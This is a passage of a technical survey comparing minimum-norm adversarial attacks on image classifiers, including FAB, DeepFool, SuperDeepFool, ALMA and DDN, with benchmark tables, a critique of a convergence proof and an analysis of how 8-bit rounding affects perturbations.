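| 0.325 | 92.5% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| 0.35 | 89.8% | 51.3% | 23.0% |

At a limit of 0.35, an evaluator using only DeepFool would report about 90% accuracy for a classifier that FAB reduces to 23%. The gap was larger in ℓ2, where at a limit of 1.5 accuracy was 93.0% under DeepFool and 12.4% under FAB with 100 restarts.

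All versions of FAB in the ablation use the extrapolation, so the experiment supports the restarts and the pull towards the original but doesn't show how much η contributes. It also doesn't separate the effect of the exact projection from that of the other changes. DeepFool stops after its first success, while FAB uses all its iterations, so some of the difference between them comes from the extra computation.

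### Comparisons with other attacks

The main rival in these experiments is projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps to increase the classifier's loss. The later version of the paper gives both attacks about the same number of network passes per restart, with 150 iterations for PGD and 100 for FAB. A selection of its results for accuracy under attack:

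| Classifier and limit | DeepFool | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, one run | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2-trained, ℓ∞ 0.2 | 73.8% | 26.5% | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ2-trained, ℓ2 2.5 | 67.4% | 37.6% | 45.6% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 37.3% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, ℓ2 0.2 | 51.2% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32.9% | 29.6% | 23.8% | 23.3% |

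"ℓ2-trained" and "ℓ∞-trained" mean adversarially trained in that norm. A single run of FAB beats DeepFool in every row. On CIFAR-10 it also comes close to or beats PGD with 100 restarts, but restarts matter more on MNIST.

FAB was not the best attack everywhere. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST classifier from the ablation, at a limit of 0.35, FAB reduced accuracy to 23.0%, while PGD with 500 restarts reduced it to 17.5% and a related attack called DAA reduced it to 11.7%. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, at an ℓ1 limit of 12.5, the elastic-net attack EAD was slightly stronger than FAB, reducing accuracy to 7.1% compared with 8.7%. Croce and Hein say that no single attack was best in all cases.

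### Scale invariance

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number a, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change its decisions. Croce and Hein point out that FAB's result doesn't change either. Scaling turns the margin f into af and its gradient into a∇f, so a cancels in every distance |f|/‖∇f‖, and the linear boundary, the projections and the mixing weight stay the same. The final search is also unaffected because it uses a ratio of margins. DeepFool has the same property if it works with logits.

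Attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lack this protection. With two classes, that gradient is ∇f divided by 1 + e^(−f). At f = −20, the divisor is about 5 × 10⁸, so the gradient is tiny but still has a direction. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes f to −200 and raises the divisor to about 10⁸⁷. In single precision, the gradient then rounds to zero, and a PGD attack on this loss cannot move. The classifier looks robust, although its boundary has not changed. FAB calculates the same distance before and after the scaling, since 200/(10‖∇f‖) equals 20/‖∇f‖.

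The protection covers only a uniform change of scale. Suppose a classifier's margin along a line is f = t − 1, and we replace it with f³. Every decision stays the same, but at t = 0 the new margin is −1 with a slope of 3, so the linearised step covers only a third of the distance to the boundary. With η = 0.05, each step closes roughly 35% of the remaining gap, and FAB approaches the boundary without crossing it. Scale invariance also doesn't help if the scores are flat around the input or their gradients point in a useless direction.

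### FAB in AutoAttack and other software

FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and researchers still use it there, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). The AutoAttack paper, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), uses the targeted version with nine target classes and keeps all settings fixed across datasets, models and norms. The default overshoot in Croce's code is η = 0.05, so unless users change it, attacks on ImageNet classifiers use a smaller overshoot than the 0.3 in the FAB paper.

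The AutoAttack code also differs from the published algorithm in ways that affect distance measurements. It has the backward step but no final search. Once it finds a perturbation within the limit ε, it skips that image in later restarts and for the remaining target classes. If the shortest perturbation from a run is longer than ε, the code discards it, and if this happens in every run, the code returns the original image. This makes sense for measuring accuracy at a fixed limit, but the returned lengths are not FAB's best estimates of the distance to the boundary. To get those, an evaluator has to run each restart and target class separately, keep the shortest result for each image and add the final search.

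Torchattacks (also known as adversarial-attacks-pytorch) uses the same η and β but runs only 10 iterations by default, compared with 100 in most of Croce and Hein's experiments. The attack therefore has fewer steps in which to move back towards the original, so the distance it finds with this default may be too large even when the success rate is high.

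## SuperDeepFool: shortening and redirecting the perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that DeepFool reliably and accurately estimates minimal perturbations, although they didn't know the true minimum for their networks. An evaluator can still test for two properties of a minimal ℓ2 perturbation. A minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary and, if the boundary is smooth, meets it at a right angle.

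Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who include one of DeepFool's authors, found that DeepFool's perturbations often lacked both properties. Their attack, SuperDeepFool (SDF), adds a step that corrects the direction, and they use a line search to correct the length.

A perturbation can have both properties without being minimal. For the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 and the starting point (1, 0.5), the nearest boundary point is 0.350 units away. The farthest point of the ellipse, about (−1.99, −0.10), is 3.05 units away, and the path to it also meets the boundary at a right angle. The tests can therefore show that a perturbation is too long, but not that it is the shortest.

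### How DeepFool did on the two tests

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether perturbations end on the boundary by using the shrinking experiment from the discussion of overshoot. DeepFool's success rate fell sharply only when its perturbations were shrunk to about 0.9 of their original length. SDF's success rate fell almost immediately, as expected for perturbations that end on the boundary.

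The test of direction measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient of the margin function, which is 1 for a minimal perturbation. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per network, DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 on LeNet (about 27 degrees), 0.14 on ResNet-18 (about 82 degrees) and 0.21 on the larger WRN-28-10 (about 78 degrees).

DeepFool's direction on ResNet-18 was much better than chance, even at an angle of 82 degrees. That angle has a cosine of about 0.14, while two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

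Where the gradient is measured also matters. For their histogram of angles, the authors describe shrinking each perturbation until it ended on the boundary and taking the gradient there. For the three cosines above, they describe taking the gradient at the end point of the unshortened perturbation, which may lie well past the boundary. The gradient there can differ from the boundary's normal, so a low cosine may be partly due to the perturbation's excess length.

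### What a line search removes

A line search needs no gradients. It starts with the original and perturbed inputs, only one of which has the original class, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that still has only one end in that class. Ten steps, each using one forward pass, locate a crossing to within 0.1% of the original perturbation's length. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search may not find the first crossing, but it always keeps a successful perturbation.

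Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the effect on a standard WRN-28-10 and three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which came from Rony, Augustin and Rade and their respective colleagues. The median ℓ2 lengths were:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | Length removed | SDF | SDF with line search | Length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
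| Rony | 1.02 | 0.87 | 15% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 4% |
| Augustin | 1.73 | 1.40 | 19% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 2% |
| Rade | 1.36 | 1.13 | 17% | 1.09 | 1.04 | 5% |

The line search removed 15% to 19% of DeepFool's median length. An overshoot of 0.02 accounts for only about 2% of that length, so most of the removable length must have come from linearised steps that landed past the boundary. The percentages for the standard network are imprecise because the rounded values, 0.19 and 0.16, are consistent with any reduction from 11% to 21%.

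After the line search, most of the remaining excess length comes from the perturbation's direction. On the standard network, DeepFool's shortened perturbations were still 78% longer than SDF's (0.16 against 0.09). They were 54% longer on the Augustin network, 19% longer on the Rony network and 9% longer on the Rade network. Direction was thus the larger source of error on the standard and Augustin networks, while on the Rade network the line search removed more excess than a better direction did.

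DeepFool's median perturbation on WRN-28-10 is 1.9 times as long as SDF's in the table, a smaller difference than the cosines would imply if the boundary were flat. With a flat boundary, a perturbation with DeepFool's cosine of 0.21 would be almost five times as long as necessary, and one with SDF's cosine of 0.80 would be 1.25 times as long, which gives a ratio of 3.8. The cosine is therefore useful for detecting a wrong direction, but it doesn't translate directly into excess length.

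### The projection step

Let x₀ be the original input, x the current point and r = x − x₀ the displacement so far. SDF's extra step replaces r with its component along the gradient at x:

r′ = (rᵀ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²) ∇f(x).

The new point is x₀ + r′. The length of r′ is ‖r‖ |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between r and the gradient, so the projection never lengthens the perturbation.

Suppose the original input is at the origin, the boundary is the flat line x₂ = 1, and an attack has reached (2, 1), so r = (2, 1). The gradient of f = x₂ − 1 is (0, 1), and rᵀ∇f = 1, so the projection gives r′ = (0, 1). This removes the sideways movement and reduces the length from 2.24 to the minimum of 1. A line search along r could not shorten the perturbation, because every shorter perturbation in that direction stays on the original side of the boundary.

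The projection doesn't remove an overshoot. With η = 0.02, the same displacement becomes (2.04, 1.02), which the projection maps to (0, 1.02). The direction is now right, but the perturbation is still 2% too long.

The new point is the point closest to x₀ on the hyperplane that passes through x perpendicular to the gradient. SparseFool uses the same kind of hyperplane but minimises the ℓ1 distance from the current image, not the ℓ2 distance from the original. FAB also projects the original input but gives that projection a small weight instead of using it as the new point.

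### The SDF(m, n) family

SDF(m, n) alternates m DeepFool steps with n projections and repeats the cycle until the decision changes. The version called simply SDF is SDF(∞, 1), which works as follows:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until it finds a misclassified point x̃.
2. Compute w, the gradient of the new class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score, at x̃.
3. Project the total displacement x̃ − x₀ onto w, and move to the resulting point.
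4. Stop if that point is misclassified. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The class that DeepFool reaches determines which boundary the projection uses, and a later cycle can reach a different class.

On the ellipse, DeepFool moves from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9), a perturbation of length 0.447 before the overshoot. The gradient at the end point is (2.4, 7.2), and projecting the perturbation onto it changes the perturbation from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.14, 0.42). The new point is still across the boundary, so the loop ends with a length of 0.443, almost as long as before. A line search then reduces the length to 0.3496, within 0.001% of the minimum. The same search along DeepFool's original direction gives a length about 1% above the minimum.

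Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared several members of the family. The cosines below come from three CIFAR-10 networks, and the lengths and gradient counts come from a separate small CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Cosine, LeNet | Cosine, ResNet-18 | Cosine, WRN-28-10 | Median ℓ2 length | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 14 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 22 |
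| SDF(1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 26 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 30 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 32 |

The full SDF attack reduced the median perturbation length by a third and needed just over twice as many gradients as DeepFool. Repeating the projection three times gave slightly worse results than doing it once. Taking more DeepFool steps before projecting helped, presumably because the gradient is a better guide to the boundary when measured near it.

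### When the cycles settle on the nearest point

To see the effect of several cycles, let f(x) = x₁ − 1 − 0.25x₂², whose boundary is a parabola, with the original input at the origin. The boundary bulges towards the input, and its nearest point is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. Suppose DeepFool has reached (1.25, 1), which is on the boundary but 1.60 units from the input.

The projection leads to (0.6, −0.3), back in the original class. Further DeepFool steps approach the boundary near (1.014, −0.238), at a distance of 1.04 from the origin. Another cycle leads to about (1.003, 0.114), at a distance of 1.01. The sideways error changes sign each cycle and soon shrinks by about half each time.

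The rate depends on how sharply the boundary bends. Let d be the distance to the nearest point and κ the boundary's curvature there, which is 0.5 in this example. Close to that point, each cycle multiplies the sideways error by about −κd. If κd is greater than 1, the cycles move away from the point instead of converging to it. *Revisiting DeepFool* justifies the method by citing earlier findings that decision boundaries curve little near ordinary images, as this calculation requires.

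The parabola also shows why SDF can need an overshoot. The projection of a boundary point always lies on the boundary's tangent line at that point, and here that line is in the original class except where it touches the boundary, so without an overshoot the test in step 4 would never succeed. If the attack lengthens the total displacement by 2% before projecting, the test succeeds once the sideways error is small enough.

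### The convergence proposition and its proof

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a result about each of SDF's two operations, but not about the alternation between them.

They show that repeating the projection either aligns the displacement with the gradient or shrinks the displacement to zero. It can shrink to zero because the projection does not take into account where the boundary is. On the parabola, the gradient at the boundary point (2, 2) is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the displacement, so a single projection returns the attack to the original input.

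Their result for DeepFool concerns a two-class margin function in a ball of radius R around the original input. The proposition assumes that:

- the ball contains a point where f = 0,
- the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance,
- the gradient's norm is at least ζ throughout the ball,
- R is smaller than ζ²/L².

It concludes that the linearised steps converge to a point on the boundary. The last assumption can't be right as written, because R is a distance and ζ²/L² is a squared distance. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the unit used for pixel values.

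The error is in the proof. After a step of length sₙ, the margin is at most Lsₙ²/2 in absolute value, so the next step satisfies

sₙ₊₁ ≤ Lsₙ² / (2ζ).

This is correct. To show that the steps shrink, the proof also needs an upper limit on |f| inside the ball, and it uses 2LR. But L limits how fast the gradient changes, not how fast f changes. The limit should be 2GR, where G is the largest gradient norm in the ball. Since sₙ is then at most 2GR/ζ, the inequality becomes

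sₙ₊₁ ≤ (LGR / ζ²) sₙ,

and the steps shrink if R < ζ²/(LG). This condition doesn't depend on the unit. The proof's last line uses yet another condition, R < ζ²/L, which matches neither the proposition nor the corrected calculation.

The difference is large enough to make the proposition false. A counterexample is f(t) = arctan(t/1000), starting at t = −2,000 with a ball of radius 2,500, which contains the zero at t = 0. The smallest slope in the ball is about 0.000047 and L is about 0.00000065, so ζ²/L² is about 5,250 and the stated condition holds. But the iterates go to 3,536, then to about −13,950, and keep moving farther from zero. The corrected limit is about 3.4, so the corrected condition does not hold for this ball.

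The DeepFool attack would stop at 3,536 because the decision has changed there. Its perturbation would be 5,536 units long although 2,000 were enough.

The proof also assumes that every step stays inside the ball, which needs a separate argument. The older results on Newton's method by Walker and Watson and by Polyak and Tremba are a safer basis for claims about DeepFool's convergence. *Revisiting DeepFool* acknowledges that the complete SDF algorithm still lacks even a local guarantee.

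### Comparison with other minimum-norm attacks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SDF with FAB, FMN and three other attacks that search for small ℓ2 perturbations. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) keeps the perturbation on a sphere whose radius it adjusts, and FMN extends this idea to other norms. ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained optimisation. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) minimises a weighted combination of perturbation size and a term that rewards misclassification.

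They gave FAB, FMN, DDN and ALMA budgets of 100 and 1,000 iterations and reported the better result. Each cell gives the success rate, median ℓ2 length and number of gradients, based on 1,000 images per dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 100%, 0.10, 100 | 100%, 0.68, 100 | 100%, 0.10, 100 | 100%, 0.85, 100 |
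| DDN | 100%, 0.13, 100 | 100%, 0.73, 100 | 99.9%, 0.17, 1,000 | 99.7%, 1.10, 1,000 |
| FAB | 100%, 0.11, 100 | 100%, 0.77, 210 | 99.3%, 0.10, 900 | 100%, 0.81, 900 |
| FMN | 97.3%, 0.11, 100 | 99.7%, 0.81, 100 | 99.3%, 0.10, 1,000 | 99.9%, 0.82, 1,000 |
| C&W | 100%, 0.12, 90,000 | not reported | 100%, 0.21, 82,667 | 99.9%, 1.17, 52,000 |
| SDF | 100%, 0.09, 25 | 100%, 0.65, 46 | 100%, 0.09, 37 | 100%, 0.80, 49 |

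SDF has the smallest median in every column, but often by only 0.01, which is the precision of the figures. Its speed advantage is clearer. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, SDF took 0.48 seconds, C&W took 735 seconds, and the other attacks took 1.42 to 2.33 seconds.

The results were less one-sided when a line search was added to every attack. ALMA then had a smaller median than SDF on the Rony network (0.71 against 0.73), and DDN matched SDF on the Rony and Rade networks. The search reduced the medians of DDN, ALMA, FMN and FAB by at most 0.01, so a comparison without one disadvantages DeepFool the most.

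DeepFool's median on the standard WRN-28-10 is 0.19 in the line-search experiment but 0.26 in the later paper's comparison with other attacks, so SDF's apparent improvement over DeepFool depends on which figure is used. On a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, DeepFool succeeded on 98.2% of CIFAR-10 images with a median of 0.29 and 19 gradients, while SDF succeeded on all of them with a median of 0.10 and 32 gradients.

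The comparison may also favour attacks that don't constrain pixel values to the permitted range. SDF's published algorithm has no such constraint, while FMN solves a problem that includes it. The effect is probably small for such short ℓ2 perturbations, but many of the differences in the table are also small.

#### The IBP-trained MNIST network

The attacks differed more on an MNIST network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), a method that computes limits on the scores over a whole range of inputs and trains the network to keep those limits safe. The results on the full test set included:

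| Attack | Iterations | Success rate | Median ℓ2 length | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 100 | 98.90% | 4.96 | 100 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 89.08% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 100 | 67.80% | 2.14 | 100 |
| FAB | 1,000 | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| FAB | 100 | 99.98% | 5.19 | 1,000 |
| C&W | not stated | 4.63% | not reported | 90,000 |
| SDF | until success | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |

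DeepFool succeeded on 93.4% of the images. SDF's median was 9% larger than ALMA's best, but ALMA needed 19 times as many gradients. With only 100 iterations, ALMA's median was almost four times as large, although its success rate barely changed. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have missed how inaccurate the shorter run was.

C&W's success rate of 4.63% may reflect its settings or software more than the attack itself, since Cinà and colleagues tested four implementations of C&W on one network and found success rates from 51.4% to 99.3%. FAB's gradient counts are also puzzling. FAB used ten gradients per iteration on MNIST, but its count on the standard CIFAR-10 network is only 100, even though the smallest budget was 100 iterations. The authors may have counted gradients differently in the two experiments.

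On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, every attack had a median perturbation size between 1.34 and 1.37. SDF's only advantage there over the best alternatives was needing 67 gradients instead of 1,000 or more.

### When the error differs between networks

DeepFool doesn't overstate distances by the same percentage on every network, so it can also distort comparisons between them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and MobileNet with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The median ℓ2 lengths were:

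| Attack | ResNet-18, no pooling | ResNet-18, max-pooling | MobileNet, no pooling | MobileNet, max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| DDN | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ALMA | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SDF | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Max-pooling makes ResNet-18 more than twice as robust when robustness is measured with DeepFool, but only 31% more robust when it is measured with SDF. Most of the improvement measured with DeepFool arises because its perturbations are even farther from minimal on the network with pooling than on the one without.

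DeepFool's excess was larger on the ResNet-18 with max-pooling, even though that network had a lower average curvature at the original images, relative to the size of the gradient, than the one without (14.9 against 22.8). Curvature at the images therefore doesn't explain the difference. Measuring it there may miss what happens along DeepFool's path, so it can't replace a second attack as a check.

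SDF and FMN also disagreed about adversarially trained networks. SuperDeepFool compares a WRN-28-10 fine-tuned on SDF perturbations with the Rony network, which was trained on DDN perturbations. SDF gave median distances of 1.01 for the first network and 0.73 for the second, while FMN gave 1.43 for both. FMN's distances were clearly too large, since SDF had found much shorter perturbations. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the two networks were also nearly equal, at 68.1% and 67.5% accuracy, but at a limit of 0.4 the SDF-trained network reached 79.7% and the Rony network 73%.

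### SDF inside AutoAttack

Because SDF takes little computation, it is also useful for finding easy cases before slower attacks run. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced one of AutoAttack's four components, a targeted version of projected gradient descent, with SDF. They limited SDF to ten iterations and shrank any perturbation longer than the ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

On four adversarially trained networks, this reduced the average number of gradients by 23% to 65%. Accuracy under attack fell from 63.4% to 62.2% on one network but rose from 67.6% to 68.4% on another, so the replacement can make the evaluation weaker. Running SDF before all four original attacks avoids that risk, and the authors report that this version was still up to twice as fast as AutoAttack.

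Shrinking a perturbation to fit the limit rarely helps if it is already close to minimal, because the image then returns to its original class. In this setting, SDF helps mainly on images where it finds the decision boundary within the limit.

### Targeted attacks, other norms and limitations

To make SDF targeted, the authors run a targeted version of DeepFool and project using the gradient for the chosen class. Against a standard WRN-28-10, this attack succeeded on 98.2% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a median length of 0.22 and 25 gradients. DDN succeeded on all the images, with a median length of 0.25. The authors don't know why SDF fails to converge on the remaining 1.8%.

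An ℓ∞ version replaces the projection with a step that changes every input value by the same amount:

r′ = ((x̃ − x₀)ᵀw / ‖w‖₁) sign(w).

On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the ℓ∞ version of SuperDeepFool had median perturbation lengths of 0.019 and 0.027, compared with 0.024 and 0.035 for FMN and 0.031 and 0.043 for DeepFool. DeepFool also failed on about 3% of images. The improvement over DeepFool is similar on both networks, but two networks are a small test for a version the authors present only as a possible extension.

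*Revisiting DeepFool* also lists gradient masking as a limitation, because SDF, like DeepFool, needs informative gradients. The user also can't set in advance how much computation SDF will use. FMN and ALMA can return their best perturbation after any number of iterations, but stopping SDF early may leave it without a successful perturbation.

### Independent software and newer attacks

The comparisons above between SDF and its rivals all come from SDF's developers. Others can repeat them with separate software, Jérôme Rony's adversarial-library. Ecosyste.ms' *adv-lib* lists an ℓ2 implementation of SuperDeepFool in that library, alongside DeepFool, DDN, FMN, ALMA and FAB, but gives no measurements.

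The strongest alternatives have also changed since 2023. Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding the attack or extra computation that improved the results most per unit of computation. Their candidates included DDN, FMN and ALMA but not DeepFool, SDF or FAB. For ℓ2, they selected ALMA, PDGD (a primal-dual attack) and APGDmin (a new attack), but not DDN or FMN. SDF's advantage over DDN and FMN therefore doesn't show how it would compare with the attacks a current evaluation would use.

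APGDmin uses a linear approximation of the boundary only to choose its initial perturbation limit. It then takes projected gradient steps within the limit. When it finds a misclassified point, it shrinks the limit towards the length of its best perturbation; otherwise, it expands it. Scionis and colleagues allow up to 500 steps per run. A fair comparison with SDF would therefore have to report both perturbation length and computation, or start APGDmin from SDF's result and measure how much shorter the perturbation becomes.

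## Going further past the boundary on purpose

A perturbation that only just crosses the boundary suits measuring the distance to it. It is less useful if the image has to stay misclassified after someone saves it to a file, fool a second network, or receive a confident wrong label. The best examples for adversarial training also need not lie close to the boundary.

An attack can go further past the boundary by using a larger η, which lengthens the displacement by a set percentage, or a stricter stopping rule, which keeps the attack running until the new class leads by a set amount. Either way, the length of the final perturbation is no longer an estimate of the distance to the boundary. An evaluator who also wants that distance should save the perturbation when it first crosses the boundary.

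### Training on enlarged perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned their four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five extra passes through the data, at half the previous learning rate. They trained one copy of each network only on DeepFool examples, another only on fast gradient sign examples, and a third on the original images. DeepFool examples raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by 50% and that of Network in Network by about 40%, as measured with DeepFool. Fast gradient examples sometimes lowered it. The test errors on ordinary images afterwards were:

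| Network | Original images | DeepFool examples | Fast gradient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The DeepFool paper suggests that the fast gradient perturbations were too large. It tests this by fine-tuning a network on DeepFool perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 and 3, which corresponds to an extra overshoot of 0, 1 and 2. The network became less robust as the multiplier grew. The paper plots this result as curves but gives no numbers in the text. Because the directions stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of length, which the comparison with fast gradient examples could not do.

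Their explanation is that an enlarged perturbation can turn one digit into another. They show a "1" that looks more and more like a "7" as the multiplier increases. Its training label is still "1", so the network learns from a wrong label.

This explanation is plausible for MNIST, where DeepFool's perturbations for LeNet average 20% of the image's length, and tripling them gives 60%. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the fast gradient perturbations raised the test error even though they were only 12% or 13% of the image's length. Perturbations of that size are unlikely to turn a ship into a horse. The DeepFool paper also suggests that overly perturbed images are unlike anything in the test data, which fits the CIFAR-10 results better. On GoogLeNet, a tripled perturbation would still be under 0.6% of the image's length, so the harm from a given multiplier probably depends on the dataset.

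Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, also found that examples close to the boundary were better for training. They compared training on fast gradient examples with training on examples from DDN and from their own attack, boundary projection (BP), both of which look for short perturbations. They then attacked each network with three methods. On CIFAR-10, the smallest average ℓ2 length that any of the three found with 100 iterations was 0.21 before adversarial training, 0.24 after training on fast gradient examples, 0.68 after DDN examples and 0.69 after BP examples. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the perturbations also differed in direction and the networks were trained on different schedules.

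### Why small perturbations disappear in 8-bit images

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but attacks work with real numbers. Saving the attacked image rounds every value, so a change of less than 0.5 disappears.

Suppose an attack on a 224 × 224 colour image finds a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.31, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The image has 150,528 values, so the root-mean-square change is 0.31/√150,528, or about 0.0008, which is 0.2 of a grey level. If every value changed by this amount, rounding would restore the original image exactly. For the changes to reach half a grey level, η would have to be about 1.45 rather than 0.02. Each change would then round up to a full grey level, and the saved perturbation would have a length of 1.52, almost five times the original.

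An ℓ∞ DeepFool step changes every value by the same amount, so rounding the image completely erases a single step smaller than 0.5/255, or about 0.002.

An ℓ2 step changes each value in proportion to its entry in the gradient, and those entries vary because some pixels affect the scores much more than others. Zhang and colleagues model a perturbation as a random direction. Under that model, the individual changes in an image this large follow a bell curve. For a perturbation of length 0.31, about 1.4% of the values, or roughly 2,100, change by more than half a grey level and so survive rounding.

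These values account for more than their share of the effect, but not enough to keep the saved image past the boundary. If the margin function is linear and its gradient follows the same bell curve, the saved image keeps only about 19% of the margin the attack gained. Raising η to about 0.49 would bring the saved image back to the boundary, with a saved length of about 0.48. The unevenness thus cuts the necessary overshoot to about a third of the 1.45 needed in the even case, but it is still far above 0.02. A few very large gradient entries would reduce it further.

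#### When the changes are larger than a grey level

Rounding doesn't erase larger perturbations, but it can still push an image back across the boundary. In this case, Zhang and colleagues treat the rounding error as random and evenly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5 grey levels. Its typical size in any one direction, including the gradient's, is then 0.29 grey levels, or an ℓ2 distance of about 0.0011, however many values the image has.

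When the perturbation is long, an ordinary overshoot is much larger than this rounding error. On MNIST, a perturbation of length 1.37 averages about 12 grey levels per value. An overshoot of 0.02 moves the image another 0.027 past the boundary, more than 20 times the typical rounding error. Rounding can still undo an attack that ends almost exactly on the boundary, even if its perturbation is long.

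Rounding also increases the squared length of a large perturbation by an average of n/12 squared grey levels, where n is the number of values in the image. In a 224 × 224 colour image, this lengthens the perturbation as much as adding a component of length 0.44 at a right angle to it. On MNIST, the corresponding length is only 0.03.

Papers should also report how they convert pixel values to integers. *DMS* (2024) distinguishes rounding to the nearest integer from truncation, which drops the digits after the decimal point. If a value of 100 rises to 100.2, both methods return it to 100. If it falls to 99.8, rounding restores 100 but truncation gives 99, so a tiny decrease becomes a change of a whole grey level.

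### Measurements with rounding

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 attack and verification programs before and after converting their outputs to integers. The conversion lowered the success rate of 14 programs, and eight of these lost more than half of their successes.

They also varied DeepFool's overshoot, using 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-34, and the confidence setting of C&W on an Inception-v3. That setting makes C&W aim for a larger lead for the new class. The last column gives the root-mean-square size of the perturbations relative to the first setting for each attack, calculated from the reported squared errors:

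| Attack and setting | Success before conversion | Success after conversion | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, η = 0.02 | 100% | 23% | 1 |
| DeepFool, η = 0.5 | 100% | 23% | 1.29 |
| DeepFool, η = 1 | 100% | 24% | 1.65 |
| C&W, lowest confidence | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| C&W, higher confidence | 100% | 99% | 1.97 |
| C&W, highest confidence | 100% | 100% | 2.90 |

A larger overshoot hardly helped DeepFool, although the bell-curve calculation suggests that η = 0.5 should save many perturbations. The implementation may partly explain this. If the program had only multiplied the same displacements by a larger factor, they would have grown by 47% and 96%, but they grew by 29% and 65%. The smaller growth would occur if the program tests the extended point after each step, because a larger η would then sometimes end the attack a step earlier, at a point that may be only just across the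 boundary.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbations did become longer on average. Bu and colleagues do not explain why the success rate stayed so low. They used each program's own conversion to integers, so the details of that conversion could also matter. The experiment is a reason not to rely on η to make perturbations survive rounding, but it used only one network and 100 images, so it doesn't show that a larger η never works.

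C&W improved because a confidence requirement makes the attack reach a minimum margin, while a large η doesn't guarantee any particular margin. However, the perturbations almost doubled in size to raise the success rate from 10% to 99%.

A line search has the opposite effect, because it moves the image back towards the boundary. Bu and colleagues found that two iterative attacks with whole-grey-level steps lost none of their successes in conversion. The Foolbox library's versions add a binary search by default, and with it the attacks lost 90% of their successes.

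#### Including rounding in the attack

An attack can also search directly for a misclassified integer image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced C&W, rounds the attack's result to the nearest integers, which it says slightly degrades the adversarial example. If necessary, it then repairs the rounded image with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in the paper, which reports success rates only after conversion to integers.

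In Bu and colleagues' MNIST test, only 22.89% of C&W's examples stayed adversarial after conversion without the greedy search, compared with 99.67% with it. This repair raised the mean squared error only from 0.00457 to 0.00460. Even a long perturbation on MNIST can therefore fail after rounding if it ends close enough to the boundary, and a few well-chosen changes can fix this while adding little length.

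*DMS* uses the gradient to decide which integer to round each value to, instead of always choosing the nearest one. It adds a second step for images that still fail after rounding.

The BP attack rounds after every update, so later updates can correct the damage from rounding. It first moves quickly across the boundary, then mostly along it, at right angles to the gradient, to shorten the perturbation. If an update crosses back into the original class, the next one moves outwards again. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the size of each update so that rounding neither cancels it nor changes the intended length of the perturbation.

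They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with an Inception-v3. With 100 gradients per image, BP succeeded on every image in all four versions:

| Treatment of integers | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.16 |
| Rounding only at the end | 1.43 |
| Rounding at each iteration | 0.32 |
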